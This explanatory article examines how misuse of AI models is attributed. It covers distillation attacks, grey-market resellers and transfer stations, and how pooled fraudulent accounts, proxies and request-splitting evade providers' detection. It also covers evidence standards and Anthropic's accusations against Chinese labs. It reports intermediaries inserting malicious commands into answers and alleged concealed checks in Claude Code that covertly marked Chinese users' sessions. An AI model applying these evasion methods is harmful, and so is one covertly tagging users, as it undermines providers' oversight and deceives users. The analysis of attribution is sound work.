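# Tracing the Misuse of AI Models Through Intermediaries and Across Borders

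## What it means to attribute misuse of an AI model

The most capable AI models run on their makers' own computers, and users rarely hold a copy. Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that sell access to their models over the internet. A customer sends a request and receives the model's answer. Providers decide who may use their models and for what, and they refuse some customers. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

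People can get around restrictions on an AI model by opening accounts under false names or buying access from an intermediary. An intermediary is anyone between the provider and the user, such as a reseller, a cloud platform, or a proxy server that passes requests along and hides where they came from. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for such use, and the answer can have serious consequences. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI labs of harvesting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, US security agencies were publicly making similar accusations.

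### Routes to a model, and what each one records

People who chat with Claude through a free or paid account use Anthropic's own website or app, so the provider deals with them directly. Besides the conversations, Anthropic automatically collects device identifiers, usage data and a location derived from the user's IP address, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and policies. Under its August 2025 policy, Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user lets the company train on them and for 30 days otherwise, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025).

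Programmers and businesses mostly use the application programming interface, or API, through which their own software sends requests straight to the model. Each request includes a key that identifies the customer's account. Anthropic puts API keys under a separate commercial contract. The provider can log request metadata such as the key, the IP address, the time and the client software. It cannot see who typed the question, because one key may serve an app with a million users. The provider may also not keep the content for long. *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party guide from BAA Atlas, lists a seven-day retention period for API requests and answers since September 2025, and some large customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores only what it needs for abuse screening.

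A cloud platform adds another company between a model's developer and its user. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, and customers have their accounts with Amazon and pay it directly, so Amazon is the first to record who they are. Anthropic forbids both Bedrock customers and its own customers from training competing models, but catching one who does may require logs from both companies.

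Resellers buy access by any of these routes and sell it on. Some have the provider's approval, but others do not, including transfer stations, which are grey-market proxies that mostly serve users in China. In both cases, the provider's log contains the reseller's account and servers. What the reseller knows about its customers, which may be no more than a chat handle and a payment, stays with the reseller.

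### Distillation, ordinary and otherwise

Much of the misuse in dispute is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends a stronger model (the teacher) many thousands of prompts, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce similar ones. The distiller can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where the student improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The teacher can write the tasks or score the attempts. All of this can be done with ordinary access to the teacher, without a copy of it.

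Distillation is also routine. Labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic acknowledged while making its accusations. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory likewise called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" before accusing Chinese companies of abusing it (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

Whether a use of a model counts as misuse depends first on the contract. Under the commercial terms that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic's customers may not use the service to build a competing product, which includes training a competing model, resell access without approval, or help anyone else do these things. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that training a model that does not compete with Anthropic's own is acceptable, though Anthropic also words the ban more broadly, to cover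 training any AI model without written permission. So an insurer that uses Claude's answers to train a small program to sort claim letters is probably fine. A start-up that uses them to train a general-purpose assistant has broken its contract, even if it opened its account honestly and paid in full.

Adversarial distillation is systematic distillation done without permission, which providers also call a distillation attack. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026), which argues for sanctions, identifies it by fraudulent accounts, infrastructure for evading detection and deliberate circumvention of a provider's defences. Whether it breaks the law as well as the provider's contract is less settled. The article treats whether systematically extracted outputs can be trade secrets as a novel question, and suggests that US computer-fraud law may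 fit better because of the false credentials.

### Account, operator, organisation, state

In an invented case, a provider notices 400 accounts, all opened within two weeks, that keep asking its model to mark programming exercises against nearly identical rubrics. The accounts start and stop within seconds of one another, 60 of them share a payment card, and all run the same unusual version of the client software. This is good evidence that the accounts belong together, and it is enough to close them, but it does not show whose they are. A reseller that spreads its customers' requests over 400 accounts would leave many of the same traces. Anthropic has described a real proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

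The provider then finds that the software on a dozen accounts attaches a username to its requests, and that an engineer called Dana uses the same username on a public code-sharing site. Dana is now a candidate for the operator, the person sending the requests. But she may be one of the reseller's hundreds of customers, responsible for only a few days' traffic, or someone else may be using her login. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the security scholar Herbert Lin compares this with a car that kills a pedestrian. Knowing that John Doe owns the car does not establish who was driving it.

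Dana's profile lists Corvid, an AI lab, as her employer, and three months later Corvid releases a model that is unusually good at marking code. These facts seem to implicate Corvid, but Dana could have been working on a side project or doing evening work for a data vendor, or Corvid could have bought a finished dataset without asking where it came from. To attribute the campaign to Corvid, an investigator would want evidence that a request log does not contain, such as an invoice, an instruction from a manager, or Corvid's training data.

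Suppose, finally, that a public investment fund owns a tenth of Corvid and the defence ministry buys its software. Neither fact shows that any official ordered the marking exercise or had heard of it. Lin uses the researcher Jason Healey's scale of state involvement, on which a state may prohibit hacking but fail to stop it, tolerate it, encourage it, direct it, or carry it out itself. Technical evidence cannot settle how involved a state must be before others may hold it responsible, because that is a legal and political choice.

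Lin divides attribution into three parts: identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. He warns that identifying one may not identify the next. With AI models, it helps to split the responsible party into organisation and state, since companies and governments face very different consequences. How much anyone needs to establish depends on what they plan to do. A provider can ban accounts without knowing any names, while a lawsuit generally needs a defendant and a trade restriction needs a company to list. Investigators can also identify the responsible party first. Before anyone has found the accounts, an intercepted message could reveal that a ministry ordered the campaign.

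### What the study of cyberattacks adds

Investigators of computer intrusions faced these problems earlier. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail. Technical work shows how an intrusion happened, operational analysis shows what kind of attacker was at work, and strategic judgement addresses who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow along the way, because files and logs are far better evidence of method than of motive.

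The quality of an attribution depends on the investigators' skills and time, how careful the adversary has been, and the breadth of sources, which intelligence officers call aperture. When intruders broke into US Defense Department and other networks in the late 1990s, a case investigators named MOONLIGHT MAZE, the digital traces were not enough. The Pentagon's team also used intercepted communications, human sources and the history of overhead images of suspect buildings before it attributed the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. For this reason, Rid and Buchanan expect capable states to do better than even very capable companies.

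A company can still get far with attribution by identifying a single person. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced an intruder's online handle, "cpyy", to registration data in the name of Chen Ping. He then found Chen's photo albums, where military hats and recognisable buildings led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Each step, from handle to operator to organisation, needed new evidence. Some leading security firms nevertheless distrusted this kind of research into individuals.

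Rid and Buchanan also make a political claim. They write that "Attribution is what states make of it", meaning that governments decide how much to spend on an answer and when it is good enough to act on, and that they spend more where the damage is greater. This is hard to apply to distillation because the damage is hard to measure. Rid and Buchanan consider indirect and delayed losses, such as a rival's slow gain from stolen know-how, the hardest to quantify, and Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a given campaign adds. A government deciding whether to commit intelligence officers to such a case therefore lacks the damage estimate that would normally guide it.

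### Where AI models differ

Lin starts his account of cyber incidents with a computer doing something it should not, for example when files vanish or a cash machine spits out notes. Model misuse may involve no such visible fault. A distiller's prompt can be a polite request for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, close to an example that Anthropic published, and the model answers it as its makers intended. The signs of trouble are volume, repetition and coordination across accounts, but a firm running thousands of near-identical tests on its own customer-service software would also send repetitive traffic in bulk. Whether such traffic is misuse depends largely on who is asking and what they will do with the answers, so a provider often has to attribute the requests, at least in part, before it can say that anything wrong has happened.

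An AI provider also starts with more of the evidence than investigators of a cyberattack do. In Lin's worked example, an attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco comes through an 84-year-old woman's machine in Arkansas, which someone has taken over from Greece. Each hop leads investigators to a computer they do not control and need a warrant or a foreign government's help to examine, and an internet company along the way may already have deleted its records. A provider runs the system that people are misusing, and for a direct customer it has the requests, answers, payment details and network data from the first day, so linking accounts to one another can be quick.

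But the provider making the accusation then holds the main log, and outsiders cannot check it unless the provider shows it to them. Lin saw a milder version of this problem in reports by security firms, which bring the firms valuable publicity and face no independent quality control. A provider has a further interest because the lab it names is usually a competitor. The log also records activity only as far as the intermediary. To trace the misuse beyond that, the provider needs somebody else's records, as the investigators in Arkansas did.

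### How sure, and for what purpose

Anthropic attributed the three campaigns "with high confidence". It listed the kinds of evidence it had used, including IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners who had seen the same actors, but it did not define "high confidence", as some security companies do. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, the term implies that multiple sources report consistently, there are few gaps and little potential for deception, and alternatives have been considered, though the judgement may still be wrong. Without the agreement of a judge or regulator, a company can act on its own confidence by closing accounts, changing what suspected users receive, warning other providers and publicly naming a suspect.

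Sophos adapted its wording from the US intelligence agencies, where high confidence generally means high-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or questionable information. Confidence describes how well supported a judgement is, which is separate from likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99, and bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Governments use such assessments to decide on diplomatic protests, sanctions or military and intelligence action. According to Lin, the working test for these decisions is whether they are reasonable given everything known,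 and the confidence required varies with the action.

The law sets a standard of evidence for some official measures. The US Commerce Department's Entity List bars companies from receiving controlled US goods and technology without a licence. To list a company, the department needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has acted against US security or foreign-policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security describes this as a relatively low bar.

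In a civil case, a claimant who attributes misuse to someone must show that its account is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Meeting it can justify damages or an order to stop. A criminal conviction, which can lead to prison, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Bringing a charge requires much less, in the United States only probable cause. Prosecutors there have used this lower standard, issuing more than a dozen indictments from 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* treats this practice as a form of attribution in itself. A jury tests the evidence only if a defendant comes to trial.

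States that accuse one another have no common court they must go to, but the law between them can be strict. A state that has been wronged may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the offender stop. Davis argues in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that international law allows no mistake about who the offender is, and so in effect requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, because a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself.

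## Poison Claude and the market in resold access

To meet any of these standards for resold access, an investigator will usually need the reseller's records. In August 2026 two researchers at Okta, a company that makes login and identity software, described one such business from the outside. For Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, they searched criminal forums and messaging apps and found more than half a dozen services advertising cheap access to AI models, including one that calls itself Poison Claude.

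Poison Claude sells Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models at 5 to 15 per cent of the official price per token, the unit of text by which providers bill. Its operators openly explain that they can charge so little because they collect accounts that hold free promotional credit. In July 2026, for example, Amazon was offering new cloud customers $100 in credit, which they could spend on Claude through Bedrock. Software assigns each request to one account in the pool, and the buyer never learns which. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency and receive a key, and their coding tools send requests to Poison Claude's server instead of Anthropic's. Okta inferred from the sellers' advertising and Amazon's offer that the Bedrock accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups.

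Two mistakes by the operators let Okta learn more. They left a status page open to anyone, and it reported 881 users, 872 of them active. These are the operators' own numbers, and since 99 per cent of users count as active, "active" may mean only that an account hasn't been closed. They also put their sales site behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites and so hides where their servers are, but forgot to do the same for the server that handles customers' requests. Okta found that server in Mumbai, hosted by Hostinger. Its location doesn't show where the operators live, but Hostinger should at least know who pays for it.

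In response to Okta's report, Cloudflare placed a phishing warning in front of the sales site, but as of 16 July it had declined to act against the address that handles the requests, which also used Cloudflare's services. The warning may put off new buyers, but it would hardly affect existing ones, whose software doesn't need to open the sales page.

Ecomagent, a similar service, sells Claude models and OpenAI's Codex and attributes its low prices to start-up credit, which can be far larger than a new customer's bonus. According to Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Google gives AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credit and Anthropic up to $100,000. Ecomagent also had an open status page, and The Hacker News put its users at nearly 970. A sample answer on its website carried an identifier typical of Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models, but none of the answers had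 that identifier when Okta tested the service. Google's cloud probably supplied Ecomagent at some point, but the sample is poor evidence of who supplies it now.

### Transfer stations

Each of these services has fewer than a thousand users. The Chinese-language market appears to be much larger, and it operates openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the market's customers as professors, students, programmers, hobbyists, companies and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Most want a good coding assistant that Anthropic will not sell them. A transfer station sells them access to one without requiring a foreign bank card, takes payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and usually charges one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, 70 to 90 per cent below the official price.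 The Washington Post found $100 subscriptions on sale for $12, according to a Russian-language summary, RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*, which also reports that Anthropic had blocked almost 700,000 accounts used in China.

Few operators run the whole business. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, other suppliers provide phone numbers and payment cards, and the station takes requests, spreads them over the accounts and replaces any that Anthropic closes. Because these firms are separate, a ban on one station leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. The stations break Anthropic's terms. They also break Chinese rules because they are unregistered AI services, though the authorities mostly leave small ones alone.

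In the criminal trade in stolen accounts, the seller hands over someone else's login or key, whereas a transfer station sells a continuing service and never gives the customer an account. When a stolen account is used, the provider's log shows the activity under an innocent customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One vendor told Okta that an account created for the purpose was better than a hacked one, because a hacked one was more likely to get shut down. The vendor was himself a swindler, and a criminal forum had already banned him.

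The two trades overlap. Qian lists accounts bought with stolen cards among the stations' supplies, alongside free credits, unused quota and shared subscriptions, but says the criminal share is difficult to verify. Anthropic gives stolen cards and keys a much larger role, though neither source provides a percentage. Anthropic can see how the accounts it catches were paid for, whereas Qian relied on public discussions and informal conversations.

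### What tests of resold access found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured part of this market. They use the term shadow APIs for services that sell access to a provider's model on the seller's own credentials, bypass regional limits and do not disclose how they reach the model. To find these services, they searched the code published with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called commercial language models, 21 sent requests to at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other code that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services, which 187 academic papers had used.

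Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration, filed in China. Four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Eleven used the same family of free relay software, so two services that look alike technically may have different owners.

The researchers then tested three of the services on eight models each, or 24 combinations. Their main tool sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with a library of known models' answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the best match was not the advertised model. Two services charged for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but returned answers that most resembled those of a small open model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services, so error alone would explain about one mismatch in 24 tests. Even so, a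 match shows only which model is probably running. Some retellings, including Qian's, extend the finding to all 17 services, but the researchers limit it to the three they tested.

Genuine models could also perform badly. All three services passed the identity test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent to about 37. The researchers suspect that the sellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money. The researchers could not establish why the drop was almost the same at all three. The services may share a supplier, which would put another unnamed business between the user and the provider.

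Swapped models complicate tracing because some people on a station's customer list may have received answers from a model other than Claude. Some intermediaries also interfere with the traffic they carry. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues tested 428 intermediaries and found nine that inserted malicious commands into the answers and 18 that misused passwords or keys in the traffic. If an account behind such an intermediary is used for harm, the customer may not have asked for it.

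### One request, from Hangzhou to Claude

Wei, an invented customer, writes software in Hangzhou and buys access from a station with a server in Singapore. He uses his coding tool to ask Claude to find a bug in a warehouse program.

His request goes first to the station. Unlike some internet relays, which pass on encrypted traffic they cannot read, a model reseller can generally read what its customers send. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the full request and answer are on its machine in plain text. Wei's network address goes no further than Singapore. The operator has it, along with his prompts and chat handle, and the payment company in China has a record of his purchase. If he had used Poison Claude, the server would have been in Mumbai and he would have paid in cryptocurrency. Many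 such services ask for no personal details.

The station next picks an account from its pool and attaches that account's key, so the request now carries the identity of whoever opened the account. Only the station's own database could connect Wei to that account at that minute, and the operator may never have kept such a record. The name on the account may be invented, or it may belong to a real stranger. Since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some users for a photo ID and a live selfie, and Qian reports that account suppliers recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to pass such checks. The verified name is then real, but the person it belongs to has never heard of Wei. The account merchant, perhaps in a third country, could explain how that person's account reached the station.

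In this example the pooled account is with Amazon, so the request goes to Bedrock. Amazon, an American company, has records of the account's sign-up details, its promotional credit and the network address the request came from. That address belongs to the server in Singapore, or to somebody's home connection if the operator also uses a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through household devices. Synthient's *Who Are The Victims of Residential Proxies?* found that these networks depend largely on the devices of people who never agreed to take part.

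Anthropic, also in the United States, is last in line. Its customer here is Amazon, so it lacks the account's billing details and the Singapore address unless Amazon passes them on. If Anthropic receives and keeps the text of the request, that text may be the only remaining link to Wei, for instance through a folder with his username or a comment naming his employer. Sometimes the text is unavailable too. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a platform for life-science researchers in countries it does not serve. The platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure and a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic started investigating after a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days.

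To trace the warehouse question to Wei, an investigator would have to combine records from the United States, Singapore and China. Without the station's database, nothing would connect him to the request, because Amazon's records lead only to the pool and the Chinese payment record shows only that he bought something from the station.

### Many customers, one pool

Suppose Wei's station spreads two million requests a day evenly across 2,000 accounts, 1,000 to each. One customer is an AI lab that sends 200,000 requests a day and collects Claude's answers for training. Each account then carries about 100 of the lab's requests and 900 from students, programmers and a shop's chatbot. No single account looks like a distiller's, and none belongs to the lab. Even if the provider works out that the 2,000 accounts are connected, that leads only to the station's operator. Banning them all would cut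 off Wei as well as the lab until the station got new accounts.

The network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February 2026 mixed its traffic in this way. Mixing can also occur within a single account. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Treating the account as one user would have tied the other customers to that research. Anthropic connected the application to a state-associated laboratory from its contents.

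Providers can therefore try sorting requests by content instead of by account. If 200,000 requests a day follow the same template, software can find them across all 2,000 accounts and group the lab's traffic as one customer's work, though without identifying the lab. The method depends on repetition, and Qian points out that someone who splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts and sends them through different accounts leaves a much fainter pattern.

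Pooling is not itself a sign of bad faith. OpenRouter, an established American service that offers many companies' models through one connection, also stands between users and providers. In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that aggregators automatically obscure information about their users. But a provider has a contract with a company like OpenRouter and someone there to ask. Most of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found gave neither a company nor a name.

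### Buying the conversations instead

A lab can also get Claude's answers without sending it any requests. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that foreign AI developers were buying logs of other people's conversations with American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The conversations came from legitimate accounts. A programmer uses Claude through an outside app, the app's owner or a routing service saves the exchanges, and a data vendor sells them. The provider's log records a real customer doing real work. Geographical blocks and identity checks don't stop the buyer, who never contacts the provider. The buyer may also never have accepted the provider's terms, so the app or the vendor is more likely to have broken a contract.

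Transfer stations are well placed for this trade because they hold every request and answer in plain text. Logs from coding tools are especially useful for training because they contain long tasks, corrections and working solutions. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the cheap tokens merely attract customers and that the real profit comes from selling the logs, which would help explain prices as low as a tenth of the official rate. In May 2026 Qian could not verify that operators were systematically selling logs. She did find several collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, on a public site for sharing AI data. Okta also mentions sales of prompts, but it cites Qian's publisher, ChinaTalk, so it adds no independent evidence.

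By September Anthropic was treating the trade as established. It said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that Claude users relied on. Anthropic did not publish the transcripts or say how it had learned of the purchase. It also said that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software. Anthropic could have discovered the purchases through that use, but it could not have discovered them this way if SenseTime's engineers had not used Claude.

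Anthropic also accused MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of running its own proxy service through a shell company to collect conversations. As evidence of this purpose, it noted that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but an ordinary transfer station might well offer the same models, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly. The claim that MiniMax owns the service matters more, and Anthropic did not publish its evidence for it.

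Buyers of logs also face the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured. If a station has swapped its models, a file sold as Claude's answers may contain answers from a cheaper model. A vendor's invoice would then prove that a lab paid for Claude's output without proving that the lab received any.

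## Anthropic's accusations against named Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three labs of sending requests to Claude and keeping the answers, a more direct method than buying conversation logs, which requires no contact with the provider. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the United States and the one Anthropic put first in its post, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges.

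Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article on the disclosure, treats 150,000 exchanges as barely a substantive experiment. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates that the two larger campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve a model. One training set for Olmo 3, an open model that the newsletter's author worked on, held 20 billion tokens.

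Anthropic attributed "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each, and gave no figure for the other labs. It also did not say which lab used the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If the 24,000 accounts include these, more than four-fifths of them belonged to an intermediary with unrelated customers, and Anthropic had to separate the labs' requests from those of other customers before counting them.

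Anthropic's post describes its evidence but does not include it, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the post to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post has no network addresses, account identifiers or log extracts, and its one prompt is an approximation. By contrast, Anthropic's September report on misuse named the malware that a Russian espionage group used, which victims can look for on their own computers. A distillation campaign leaves its traces with the provider, the intermediary and the lab, so outsiders can only consider what the kinds of clues Anthropic described would normally indicate.

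### From accounts to people

The accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic thought the operators were load balancing, or spreading requests across accounts to work faster and keep any one account from attracting attention. These clues connect the accounts to one another but don't identify who owns them, because a transfer station's pool of accounts can look the same.

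The accounts had Claude grade answers against rubrics, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and rewrite questions about dissidents and party leaders so they would pass censorship. Grades and written-out reasoning are useful for training a model, and the censorship work would suit a developer with users in China, which suggests the accounts were collecting training data for such a developer. But the requests could have come from any of several Chinese labs, or from a data vendor preparing material for one of them.

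Anthropic said request metadata led it to "specific researchers at the lab". It did not say which details it had matched, and some are much easier to fake than others. Users can change the username or time zone their computer sends. A payment card has a real holder, but the holder may have lent or lost it. A network address is harder to fake because the provider sends its response there, so a forger would need to control a machine at that address.

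If the match is right, it identifies DeepSeek employees as the operators, but it doesn't show that the company ordered the work. According to Interconnects, it is very likely that a small team was responsible and that much of DeepSeek's training organisation knew nothing about it. This is an informed guess based on the small number of exchanges. If it is correct, "DeepSeek's campaign" is a misleading name for something that some of its researchers did.

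For Moonshot, Anthropic said that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Their seniority strengthens the link to the company, since a senior manager's involvement is harder to dismiss as a private project. But a forger could copy a username from a public profile. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) lists *false flags*, or clues planted to incriminate someone else, among the main obstacles to identifying state-linked hacking groups. No published evidence suggests that anyone framed Moonshot.

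If Anthropic made an error, it seems more likely to have been including accounts that weren't Moonshot's. Anthropic did not say how many of the hundreds of accounts it attributed to Moonshot had a matching profile. If ten did, it would have attributed the rest because they behaved like those ten or shared infrastructure with them. The total of 3.4 million exchanges would then depend on how well Anthropic had grouped the accounts, since each wrongly included account would add all its traffic.

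This work also raises a privacy problem. Under its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic collects names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, and the text and files that people submit. Matching requests to profiles combines some of this information with what a person has posted elsewhere. Anthropic also has a safety version of Clio, its tool for analysing usage in bulk. It limits access to this version to a small number of employees, who can link the results to individual accounts. The February post does not mention Clio, so it is unclear whether Anthropic used it here.

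Anthropic did not publish the researchers' names, which protects anyone it has misidentified from public blame. But such a person would have no way to learn of the mistake and correct it, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities. Giving sceptics the full logs would disclose personal data about the researchers, and possibly about strangers who used the same intermediary.

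### MiniMax's timetable

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic attributed the campaign using metadata and unspecified "infrastructure indicators", then checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

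Infrastructure can connect activity to an organisation, for example if the server sending the requests also hosts a service the organisation openly runs. A rented cloud server is weaker evidence because the hosting firm may later give its address to another customer.

The roadmap is more direct evidence about the company than a username, because it concerns what MiniMax was planning. However, several labs were building coding models at the time, and a vendor selling data to MiniMax would also have followed MiniMax's schedule. The rapid move to the new Claude model suggests that someone centrally controlled much of the traffic, but this could have been a reseller, whose customers would also want the newest model.

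Anthropic was watching before MiniMax launched its new model, so it could have made this clue much stronger by writing down which skills it expected the model to gain and giving the dated prediction to an outsider. In its post, Anthropic mentions no such prediction, only that the timings matched.

### How the accused and the critics replied

The three labs gave no public answer at the time, and CyberScoop could not immediately reach them for *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a sceptical reaction from commentators, who recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. For *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Computer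 Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese firms' conduct differed from their own use of other people's work, and received no reply before publication.

Anthropic's own record on copyright is relevant to how much sympathy or government help it deserves, but a company with a poor record can still read its logs correctly when working out whose accounts sent the requests.

The Chinese government replied in the summer, after American officials had threatened sanctions over a newer Moonshot model. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that the US actions "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard, because American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It did not discuss any of Anthropic's clues, but argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation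 to explain them. This is a fair point about the latest American release, since a lab can't train on a model that isn't out yet, but the lab could still have distilled the previous one.

### The Alibaba letter

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article, describes the letter. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1.7 times as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined.

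Spread evenly, the total comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a single programmer could easily send.

"Operators affiliated with" is looser than Anthropic's wording in February, when it attributed each campaign to a specific lab. The phrase could cover employees, contractors or a data supplier. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic said the campaign resembled those it had described in February and targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to work through multi-step tasks. Neither news report describes any metadata or infrastructure connecting the operators to Qwen.

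Resemblance is weak evidence here. Anthropic had publicly outlined the earlier methods two months before the campaign began, and a newcomer buying from the same commercial proxies that carried the earlier traffic would look similar. The size of the account network doesn't identify a large company either, because account merchants sell in bulk. Anthropic warned in its September report that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind a cyber operation, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a skilled team.

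Alibaba staff also had ordinary reasons to use Claude. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* reported that Alibaba had barred employees from using Anthropic's coding assistant for any work from the 10th and told them to use another tool, Qoder, instead. The ban suggests that some employees had been using the assistant. Their use broke Anthropic's rule against Chinese companies, but using Claude to fix bugs is not distillation. Anthropic's total may or may not include such use.

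Alibaba imposed the ban after researchers alleged that Claude Code contained hidden checks for users in China. According to The Next Web (2026), versions released since 2 April compared the user's time zone and proxy settings with two concealed lists, one of which allegedly named Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese firms. If the settings matched, Claude Code reportedly changed the date format and a punctuation mark in its own instructions, which marked the session without an obvious alert. The checks began too late to inform the February attributions, but they would have been running throughout the campaign that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba's affiliates. Nobody has shown that Anthropic relied on them. If it did, they would be modest evidence, because users inside or outside China can set their computers to any time zone.

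The letter also had a political purpose. Anthropic sent it before a committee hearing on AI and, Eastland reported, asked the government to penalise firms that distil without permission and to clarify how far competition law lets American labs share information. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and risked losing customers to cheaper Chinese models. It benefited from naming a large Chinese company, though this does not make the accusation false. Nobody outside Anthropic had tested the claim when Alibaba's American shares fell by more than 3 per cent on the news. Alibaba declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it disputes a separate US claim that it supports China's armed forces.

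Anthropic's interest in the issue is most a reason for caution about its claims of how much the campaigns mattered. In February it argued that Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so did not prove that restrictions on chip exports had failed. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, partly because training on another model's outputs can make a model worse and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning requires a lab to run its own model. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, supports government restrictions on trade with the accused labs but concedes that the size of the effect is unclear and disputed.

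### OpenAI and Google make their own claims

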